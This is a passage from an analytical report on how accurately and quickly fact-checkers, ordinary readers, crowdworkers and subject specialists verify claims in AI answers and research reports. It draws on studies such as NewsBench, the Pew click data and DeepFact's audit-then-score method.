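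The fact-checkers did better largely because of lateral reading, Wineburg and McGrew's term for leaving a site almost at once to see what others say about it. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the group's name, and learned from Wikipedia why it had broken away. He returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, and only then noticed the significance of its advice that schools should single out no group for protection. Most historians and students judged the site by its own pages and never looked into who was behind it. The abstract, the references and the .org address impressed them, though anyone can add these to a website.

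Careful reading of original documents could even hinder a check. In the lawsuit task, one historian went to the court filing, as historians learn to do. He spent nearly three minutes on it and found no mention of Welch.

Fact-checkers weren't always faster. They were the slowest group when researching the lawsuit, because they read through the search results before clicking and then confirmed the name elsewhere. One student found Welch in 34 seconds on the site of a teachers' union campaigning against the lawsuit, and stopped there. A fact-checker took 50 seconds, only 16 seconds longer, to use Wikipedia and then confirm the answer in the *Washington Post*.

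The experiment is limited evidence about checking AI claims. The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. More importantly, in the first two tasks people judged sources rather than single claims. Someone could earn full marks on minimumwage.com by naming the public relations firm, without finding out whether anything in the article was true. Knowing the firm doesn't settle that, because lobbyists often publish correct figures. Only the lawsuit task resembled checking a single claim, and it had a short, well-documented answer. A checker who reads laterally can learn in a minute or two whether a page deserves any weight as evidence, but still has to work out what the evidence shows.

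### How often professionals agree

Two comparisons of published fact-checks seem to contradict each other. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which both rate American political statements on a scale. They rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on plain truths and outright falsehoods, but there was little agreement on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false".

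Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes and found 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between the ratings, they found only one conflict.

Both results can be right, because a strict comparison counts "false" and "mostly false" as a disagreement and a lenient one doesn't. The verdicts also aren't fully independent. Fact-checkers told Micallef and colleagues that they consult other organisations' work, and that when someone else has already checked a claim, they may call just one expert and link to the earlier article. Near-perfect agreement between published verdicts therefore doesn't mean that two people working separately would agree as often.

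### Expert judgments of AI news answers

NewsBench, a May 2026 study by Wilde and colleagues, tested AI answers more directly by having experts judge the claims in AI systems' answers about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the rules, and specialists with fact-checking experience applied them. These specialists saw the user's question, the whole answer and the date it was written, so that they wouldn't penalize the AI system for missing later events. They could mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. All other claims counted as true, including ambiguous and legitimately disputed ones.

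The final test used about 300 claims, which Wilde and colleagues selected so that 20% would be unsupported. At least two specialists judged each claim and a senior expert settled any disagreement. To measure how well the specialists agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The specialists reached 0.39, compared with 0.47 on an earlier set of about 200 claims.

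Two checkers with an alpha of 0.39 can still agree on about four claims in five. Suppose each marks 20% of the claims false. If they did so at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the claims. An alpha of 0.39 means that they disagree 61% as often as that, or on about 20% of the claims. But on a test set like this one, a checker who marked every claim true without reading it would also match the final label four times in five.

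The experts agreed more on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than on whether a claim was true. One likely reason is that the neutrality rules were a detailed flowchart, while the rule for facts left each expert to decide how strictly to apply it. Most of the disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can find the same speeches and votes and still disagree on whether they amount to "most states". More searching won't settle such a claim, but a rule about what counts as "most" might.

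Borderline claims matter a lot when real errors are rare. Wilde and colleagues used an AI judge to score about 12,500 answers from four models that were current in May. The share of claims it marked as false ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At such low rates, a slightly stricter reading of a few words like "most" and "all" could double a model's error rate. The comparison between models is also weakened because the judge ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore partly grading its own answers, and the judge may share some of its mistakes.

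The judge also marked claims false that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them the judge was either right or had identified a real ambiguity. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. Counting the cases where the experts had agreed with the judge from the start, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. These percentages imply that out of every 40 such verdicts, the experts had originally agreed with about 25, the reviewers found nine more correct or defensible, and six were wrong.

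Some of those nine were errors by trained people with time to search, so a disagreement between an expert and an AI rater doesn't automatically count against the AI. But the 60% combines clear expert errors with ambiguous claims, which the experts had correctly marked true under the rules. The review also covered only claims that the judge rejected and the experts accepted, so it could only improve the judge's record. Finding out how many false claims the judge had accepted would have required the same review of the claims it marked true.

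## How ordinary readers and paid non-specialists check claims

The specialists who judged claims for NewsBench had rules and experience to guide them. Most people who read an AI answer have neither, and nobody pays them to check it. If they checked carefully anyway, oversight would need much less paid checking, so it matters how often they do.

### How often readers open the sources

The most reliable evidence comes from software that logs what people do in their browsers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults through March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts at the top of many results pages. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary search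 results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

The 1% is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches. Many searches also don't call for a check. But even if the true figure were five times higher, readers would still open no sources for 95% of summaries.

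People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may still rarely open its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, yet they clicked on them at a rate of only about 12% and hovered over them at a rate of about 22%. The sample was tiny, and some students may have felt able to judge an answer about autumn leaves without opening a reference.

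Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) saw much more checking in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen, and made the answer wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. 82 people consulted at least one website that wasn't an AI tool for every question, while 63 never did. Only 1% of these visits came from links in the chatbot's answers, so people who checked nearly always ran their own search. Participants had good reasons to check more than Pew's panel did, since they knew about the tracking, had a search button next to every question and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

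More worryingly, people were no more likely to visit a website to check an answer when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who generally trusted chatbots searched less, and people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot searched more. That suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones.

Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results mislead. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which is part of France. Someone skimming the search results could easily find the same mistake. People who consulted another AI tool scored higher overall, but the benefit was clear only where the first chatbot had been right.

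Some people check by questioning the AI system itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 replies that users wrote to chatbots. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. This figure excludes people who read an answer and didn't reply, and the logs don't record whether anyone opened a link. Asking "Are you sure?" sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a minority did much of the checking. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers they responded to.

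Readers often had no link to open. In Biswas and Lin's automatic count, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% of the saved answers contained a web address. The 32% figure is rough, since about a third of the cases in a small manual review were mistakes. After correcting for that, about sixteen answers appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address.

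Surveys suggest that people check far more. The Reuters Institute, in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 9% of respondents in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Among those who used chatbots for news, the share was 42%, ranging from 56% in South Korea to 26% in Denmark, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% said they do it to verify the news, according to the technology site The Decoder.

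The 42% is a share of people who use chatbots for news, whereas Pew's 1% is a share of visits to search pages. Still, the Reuters Institute itself warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible, so the logs are better evidence of how much checking happens.

Better design might raise the figure somewhat. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people often ignore links to outside pages but engage more with evidence shown within the answer, for example under a dropdown button. People also appeared to find answers more credible when they had sources, which is a problem if most readers never open them.

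### Checking AI output at work

Workers have a stronger reason to check, because they are responsible for the result. Gaetano (2026) reported in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that accountants lose some of the time AI saves them to checking its output. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, makes a similar argument in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Kansas Press Association. She mentions an executive assistant who now sets aside time to check every itinerary and briefing that AI drafts. But Feigh doesn't think the research supports any single figure for the share of time spent checking.

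Workers' estimates of that share would need as much caution as their reports of clicking on links. Feigh cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to prefer timed experiments to surveys.

She also explains that people who intend to check may stop because writing produces visible progress, while most checks of a fairly reliable system only confirm that nothing was wrong. Airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones for a related reason. If the same is true of people checking AI claims, they could become less alert as AI systems become more accurate, and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

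### The experiment by Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues timed and scored people whose only job was to check claims. They took 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged and gave them to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to decide whether each claim was true, false or in the middle, and justify the verdict in at least 20 words. Their search bar covered the open web but blocked known fact-checking sites, so that they couldn't copy the professionals' verdicts. The researchers ran the study three times.

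A check took 8.8 minutes on average with the search bar alone, nearly four times the 2.4 minutes per sentence in the study by Jain and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from the written justification and part from the claims, which were the disputed kind that professionals choose to check.

The researchers also had volunteer graduate students check 100 of the claims. The students spent roughly 18 minutes per claim, about twice as long as the crowdworkers, and were more accurate. Fan and colleagues think the extra care probably contributed. But graduate students who volunteer to check facts differ from paid crowdworkers in more than the time they spend, so paying crowdworkers to spend 18 minutes per claim wouldn't necessarily produce the same accuracy.

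The experiment mainly tested whether a short briefing, prepared in advance, would help. One kind of briefing was a passage from Wikipedia, and another gave the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page for each person or thing the claim named. The most useful kind split the claim into about three questions and answered them. For a claim that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea for Social Security from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, for example, the questions included who invented Social Security and when Roosevelt introduced it. A language model wrote the questions and answers in one version, and people wrote them in another.

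Question-and-answer briefs made crowdworkers 10% more accurate and cut their average time to around 7 minutes. Volunteers became 4% more accurate and about 20% faster. The Wikipedia passages didn't improve accuracy. The briefs written by people worked best, but their writers had read the professional's published article on the claim, so they already knew which questions led to the verdict. Someone checking a new AI claim wouldn't have that advantage. The 7 minutes also exclude the time spent preparing the brief.

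About 45% of crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, even though skipping the search made the verdicts less accurate. For example, one brief addressed the claim that higher courts overturn close to 80% of decisions by the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court. The brief gave a typical reversal rate of around 70% for such courts and then a rate of 2.5 per thousand for the Ninth Circuit, so a worker who read only the brief could defend either verdict. The first figure presumably covers only the few cases that the Supreme Court agrees to review, but the brief didn't explain this.

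Crowdworkers and volunteers also made mistakes that more time might not fix. They relied on general understanding, and rejected one claim without citing any evidence because they thought the government couldn't enforce such a thing. When they found a total that seemed to match a statistic, they tended to accept it without checking the year or how the source counted, as a professional would have. They also couldn't tell which claims they were likely to get wrong. Their accuracy was only 4% higher on claims they had called easy, and no different between medium and hard ones. An organisation that asks lay checkers to pass difficult claims to an expert will therefore miss many that need one.

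### When searching increases belief in false claims

Fan and colleagues gave everyone a search bar, so their experiment can't show whether searching itself helps. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They showed Americans popular news articles, many from unreliable sites. In most of the experiments, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication. They rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict became the reference label.

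| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | Rise in the share of ratings calling a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | People encouraged to search, against people who weren't | 5.7 points |
| 2 | New | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, months later | The same people before and after searching | 6.6 points |
| 4 | New, about Covid-19 | The same people before and after searching | 6.7 points |
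| 5 | New | People required to search Google, against people who weren't | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, the figure rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

Aslett and colleagues attribute this to the search results. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the top ten Google results, and the researchers judged the news sites by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores them for reliability. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles was higher among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable. People who saw only very reliable sites were no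 more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. This doesn't prove that the unreliable results caused the belief, because people who see such results may differ in other ways.

One likely difference is in what they type. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article about an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that used that phrase returned an unreliable site, because few reliable publishers would use it. No search that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues call a topic like this a data void, where searches return little credible information and many poor sources that agree with one another.

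The evidence for this effect is strong enough to take seriously, but it has limits. In experiments 2 to 4, everyone searched, so some people may have changed their minds just because they looked at the article again. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem because they compare randomly assigned groups. The fact-checkers also often disagreed about the articles. When the researchers kept only the articles that would still be labeled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but lost statistical significance in two of the four experiments they retested this way. Search engines have also changed since 2021.

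This is consistent with Wineburg and McGrew's results on lateral reading, because someone who pastes a headline into a search engine and counts the matches doesn't learn who is behind the page.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Searching therefore seems more useful for improving average accuracy than for catching errors. Suppose 10 of 100 AI claims are false and searching has the same effects as in the first experiment. Checkers would accept six or seven more true claims and about half a false claim more, so their overall accuracy would rise even though they caught fewer errors.

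### AI claims with little good coverage

An AI system's false claims, like false news, can fall into a data void. If a model has picked up an error that many low-quality websites repeat, a checker who searches for the model's wording will tend to find those websites. It's safer to search for the subject in neutral words and to check whether the pages that agree have independent evidence or have copied one another.

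Claims that the model invented are different. A search for a made-up statistic about a small town may return nothing, and the checker should then mark the claim inconclusive. But the checker may instead find a page about the town, see that most of the details match, and accept the statistic too. For both kinds of claim, lay checkers need to be allowed to stop without deciding. If they have to choose between true and false, they will guess when evidence is missing, and anyone who later reads the verdict can't tell that it was a guess.

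### Pooling several lay verdicts

Since one lay verdict is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to collect several. If each checker is right with probability $p$, and the checkers' errors are independent, the chance that a majority of $n$ checkers is right (for odd $n$) is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each checker is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right about 90% of the time. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier crowdsourcing experiment in which people with a search engine were right only about 58% of the time. At that rate, it takes about 27 independent checkers for the majority to be right 80% of the time on a true-or-false question. If each spends 8.8 minutes, one claim takes nearly four hours of work, more than the roughly three hours a professional might need.

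Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, got much better value from ordinary readers. They had 1,128 Americans rate 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. The raters read only the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article in full. The average ratings of crowds of roughly 10 to 20 people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings cost around 90 cents.

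Later results are mixed. *Understanding and Combatting Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents* (Arechar et al., 2023) found that averaged lay ratings also separated true from false Covid headlines well in every country tested. But in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel et al., 2021), which collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within three days of publication, neither simple pooling nor machine learning applied to the ratings matched professional fact-checkers. Both methods worked best using only people who knew a lot about politics. Fresh stories are probably harder to judge, and sorting each story into true or false is harder than ranking articles from least to most believable.

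Allen and colleagues' result may not carry over to AI answers. Their crowds looked nothing up, so they pooled judgments of how plausible headlines sounded. That works when false stories tend to sound odd, but false claims in AI answers seldom do. A crowd can't tell from plausibility alone whether a battle took place in 1643 or 1644.

Even when checkers do research, pooling their verdicts helps less than the formula predicts. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote was only 80.6% accurate, while the formula gives about 90%. The formula fails because some claims mislead most people, and on those claims adding checkers makes a wrong verdict more likely. If only 40% of checkers get a claim right, a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 27 only about 14% of the time.

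Searches that return the same misleading pages to everyone will produce this kind of shared error, and so will a persuasive AI explanation shown to every rater. Balancing a crowd politically, as Allen and colleagues did, can cancel opposite partisan biases but not a mistake that both sides make. Pooling ratings is therefore good value for ordinary claims for which most people would find the right evidence but some would be careless. When the raters split, or when they agree on a claim with poor coverage, the money is better spent on one person who knows the subject.

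### Time and accuracy compared

The times below include the work of everyone who judged a claim. The studies used different claims, instructions and standards of accuracy, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly, and the rows together don't show that more time improves accuracy. The percentages for briefs are improvements over the same kind of checker with only a search bar.

| Checkers | Minutes per claim | Accuracy |
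|---|---|---|
| One online rater, AI-written sentence (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 | 75.1% |
| Majority vote, average of 5.5 ratings (Jain and colleagues) | About 13 | 80.6% |
| Ten people reading a headline and opening sentence (Allen and colleagues) | About 6 | Close to the agreement between fact-checkers |
| One crowdworker with a search bar (Fan and colleagues) | 8.8 | Baseline for crowdworkers |
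| One crowdworker with a question-and-answer brief (Fan and colleagues) | About 7 | 10% higher |
| One volunteer with a search bar (Fan and colleagues) | About 18 | Higher than crowdworkers |
| One volunteer with a question-and-answer brief (Fan and colleagues) | About 14 | 4% higher than volunteers with a search bar |

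## What subject specialists achieve on AI research reports

When lay checkers disagree about a claim, or when few good pages cover it, the money is better spent on one person who knows the subject. Deep research reports contain many such claims. One report listed Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue as "multi-hop" question sets used to test an AI agent called DeepResearcher. Multi-hop questions require combining facts from several places. The DeepResearcher paper does use all three sets, so a careful outsider who checked it would mark the claim as supported. But Natural Questions mostly asks for single facts, so it isn't a multi-hop set. Someone who works with these question sets would probably notice the error, but few other people would.

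This example comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University and Amazon that tested how well specialists check such reports.

### Why a neighbouring field is not close enough

The researchers first tried to check some reports themselves and found that one difficult statement could take hours. Even a slight mismatch between the report and the checker's specialty made the work slower and less accurate. For instance, a checker with PhD-level knowledge of reinforcement learning for language models struggled with a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Checkers who had moved on from a topic also struggled, because they no longer knew its latest papers. University faculty had broader knowledge than PhD students but often noticed fewer fine details.

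Asking for a second opinion didn't help much. A second checker from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. The second checker may have deferred because outsiders have to learn what a sentence's terms mean and which papers the field trusts before they can judge it. Checkers also lost concentration over long sessions. These are impressions from a pilot, without figures to support them.

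### How DeepFact tested its specialists

For the main test, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in their specialty. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, produced reports answering them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies about five students.

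Checking whole reports would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled about 40 claims from each. Each claim was a full sentence, and it failed if any part of it failed. They favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an AI rater had marked as doubtful.

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test claims, for which the researchers already knew the right verdict. They made the false ones by taking real sentences from the reports and adding the kinds of errors research agents make. In a report on soil bacteria, they swapped the names of two studies, so each was credited with the other's finding. Elsewhere, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a report on language learning, they changed perseverance from "among the factors" linked to better listening scores to the primary factor. The true test claims were narrow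 statements, such as a specific statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source.

Working without AI help, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden test claims. They reported high confidence in their verdicts. They knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay of about $30 an hour depended on passing them.

### What the 60.8% measures

The specialists' 60.8% score mostly reflects how often they missed an error, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors and only 23 were true. Marking every claim "unsupported" without reading any would have scored 84%. The score therefore doesn't show that specialists misjudge four in ten claims in an ordinary report.

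The counts give a rough range for the detection rate, the share of false claims that a checker marks as false. A score of 60.8% means 87 right verdicts and 56 wrong ones. Only 23 of the claims were true, so the specialists wrongly rejected at most 23 and must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. That puts the detection rate between 53% and 73%. The top of this range is implausible, because the specialists would have had to reject every true claim. If they rejected three of the true claims, they caught 56% of the errors.

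A checker with those rates would have a much higher overall accuracy on an ordinary report. If a quarter of the report's claims were unsupported, the checker would judge about 79% of all the claims correctly but still miss nearly half of the unsupported ones. For oversight, those missed errors matter more than the overall accuracy.

This calculation treats "inconclusive" and "contradicted" as the same verdict. Huang and colleagues merged the two into "unsupported" when they scored AI raters. They don't explicitly say they did the same for the specialists, but they probably did, because they classify the hidden claims only as supported or unsupported. If they required the exact verdict, some of the 56 mistakes were mix-ups between "inconclusive" and "contradicted", and the specialists missed fewer errors than calculated here.

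With 143 claims, chance alone could move the score by about eight percentage points in either direction, and with so few specialists the real uncertainty is larger. The reference labels seem sound, because the specialists agreed with 99.3% of them about a month later, after the researchers revealed how they had made the hidden claims. Some of the planted errors took little expertise to catch. Opening the two soil studies would have exposed the swapped names, so the specialists probably missed some errors because they were tired or in a hurry.

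### Auditing an AI's objections

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists audit labels, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. The specialists' own verdicts are the first labels. An AI rater checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the current label, it has to submit a verdict with evidence and reasons. The specialist compares the AI's case with the existing one and changes the label only if the AI's is stronger. After the audit, the researchers score the AI rater against the revised labels. A better AI rater can then challenge those labels in another round.

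The specialists went through three such rounds. The researchers told them that both the AI's verdicts and the specialists' contained mistakes, but not how good each AI rater was. The researchers' own AI rater, DeepFact-Eval, made the challenges in the last two rounds.

| Round | AI rater making the challenges | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Test claims needing a specialist | Share of specialists' time |
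|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end, only 13 of the 143 labels were wrong. Even if all 13 were missed errors, the final labels caught at least 89% of the planted errors, compared with at most 73% in the first round. The improvement is therefore large no matter how the mistakes were split between true and false claims.

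Huang and colleagues also report who corrected whom. Their percentages add up to the first audit round's score, and they convert exactly into counts:

| Specialist alone | AI rater | Specialist after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
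| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |

The specialists alone were right on 87 claims, the AI rater alone on 104, and the specialists after the audit on 115. The specialists accepted the AI's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong. They over-relied on the AI, meaning they accepted its wrong verdict, in only 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right. The accepted corrections therefore far outnumbered the errors from over-reliance.

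The procedure cannot catch a mistake that the specialist and the AI rater share, as happened on 16 claims, because the AI rater challenges only the labels it disagrees with. The stronger AI raters in later rounds must have exposed at least three of these 16 mistakes, because the specialists corrected more labels after the first audit than the other 12 mistakes can account for.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the difference between the two jobs. Someone starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases already on the screen. That explanation is probably right, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, since the specialists saw the same claims up to four times and no comparison group took a second look without the AI's arguments.

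I would also expect planted errors to suit an AI rater unusually well.

A planted error contradicts a text that the AI can find by searching, but many natural mistakes don't contradict any single page. For example, one report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The specialist found reviews that praised it but none that established it as the best, so they marked the claim inconclusive. The rise to 90.9% doesn't show how much the labels improved on claims like this.

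The revised labels are also biased towards the AI raters that helped revise them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the final labels with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, but both versions had proposed changes to those labels. The researchers recognise the risk and plan a new expert audit whenever updates change more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Twenty-five minutes per claim

The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours. It contains 944 claims, made up of the 621 test claims and 323 claims from computer science reports that the researchers' own team checked. The average is therefore

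400 × 60 ÷ 944 ≈ 25 minutes per claim

over all rounds. If the test claims took the average time, the shares in the table of rounds give a cost for each stage. The first check, without AI help, took about 17 minutes per claim, close to the 18 minutes that Fan and colleagues' student volunteers spent. A claim that needed attention in the first audit took another nine minutes, and one in either later audit took about five.

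At 25 minutes each, the 40 sampled claims from one report take about 17 hours to check. A report with 300 claims would take 125 hours, or more than three working weeks, and cost $3,750 at the specialists' pay rate. The first check alone would take 83 hours.

The 125 hours may be too high for a typical report, because the sample was weighted towards important and doubtful claims, and a complete check would include many easier ones. But it could also be too low, because it assumes that the checker stays as alert in the third week as on the first day, and the pilot gives good reason to doubt this. Dividing the report among several people would help only if they all worked in the same narrow field.

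The first check took most of the specialists' time. The three audits took 34.5% of it and raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to simulate auditing a random subset of the disputes in each round. Auditing three-quarters of them gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, nearly the same as auditing them all. Auditing half gave 85.3%, and auditing a quarter gave 76.2%. Also requiring an AI auditor to approve each change made little difference. The labels were slightly better after the second audit and slightly worse after the third.

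The audits don't remove the need for specialists, however. In the last round, 29% of the test claims still needed one.

### How many claims fail

Excluding the planted errors, the specialists ultimately judged 27% of the test claims unsupported. One report stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of American participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release the report cited was about other data.

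The 27% is not the error rate of a whole report, because the sample deliberately overrepresented doubtful claims, a sentence failed if any detail in it failed, and "unsupported" includes claims that nobody could settle. The reports also came from 2025 systems that newer ones have since replaced.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in *Kosmos*, their paper on an AI system of the same name that they built for scientific research. They had scientists judge 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists couldn't use the AI's code or citations as evidence, so for most statements they had to search the literature or repeat the data analysis. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. The rate was 82.1% for statements based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that interpreted or combined findings.

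The scientists' comments show how much subject knowledge a verdict can require. One evaluator rejected a statement that carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain, has a specialised role at the cell membrane, where it removes certain reactive substances other than aldehydes. The evaluator accepted the statement's claim that carnosine binds metals. But carnosine dissolves in water, which makes a special role at the membrane doubtful, and it is known for removing aldehydes in particular.

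Mitchener and colleagues didn't describe any hidden test claims, so readers can't tell how many errors their scientists missed. If the scientists caught 60% of the false statements and rejected no true ones, the 20.6% they rejected would imply that about 34% of all the statements were false. Any true statements they wrongly rejected would lower that estimate. An error rate from expert review is hard to interpret without a measure of the experts' accuracy.

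### Faster checks by specialists

Specialists in earlier work spent far less time on each claim. In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 484 people across 32 fields, each with training and at least three years' work experience in their field, to write questions and then check AI answers to them. Checking an answer took 13.8 minutes on average, and answers averaged 5.8 sentences, so each sentence took about 2.4 minutes. In that time the experts rated the sentence's accuracy, relevance and sources, and corrected it where necessary. They marked just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest the experts may have had too little time to be more confident.

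A later recheck suggests that many of the confident verdicts were wrong too. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences that the ExpertQA experts had marked either "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect", 100 of each. DeepFact-Eval, an AI system, disagreed with 90 of the verdicts. The researchers set aside 14 of those sentences because they made no checkable claim, and had specialists recheck 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict. The specialists agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. One ExpertQA expert had marked as definitely correct the claim that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk, although many do.

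If the other 46 disputes went the same way, about 71 of the 200 original verdicts were wrong. This doesn't give the error rate for all of ExpertQA, because half the sample came from the much rarer "definitely incorrect" verdicts. The specialists could also use AI tools during the recheck, and those tools may make some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval.

Doctors worked at almost the same pace. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, some written by AI and others by doctors, against the patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours, or 2.4 minutes per judgment and 7.3 minutes per statement.

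The clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on atomic claims from the AI-written summaries, but only 31% to 34% of the time on statements that at least one of them had marked "not supported". Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, because choosing statements with at least one such verdict favors those the clinicians disagreed about. If Chung and colleagues counted agreement by pairs, as is usual, their figure is what a typical two-to-one split among three clinicians would produce, since one of the three pairs agrees (33%). The clinicians mostly agreed that correct statements were correct, but seldom all agreed that a given statement was unsupported.

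These clinicians had all the evidence in one patient's record. Ready access to evidence seems to affect speed more than expertise does. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three professional annotators in Japan, who were not subject specialists, judged 1,952 claims using up to ten web pages chosen in advance. They took about three minutes per judgment. The specialists in DeepFact had to search a whole research literature and decide when they had seen enough.

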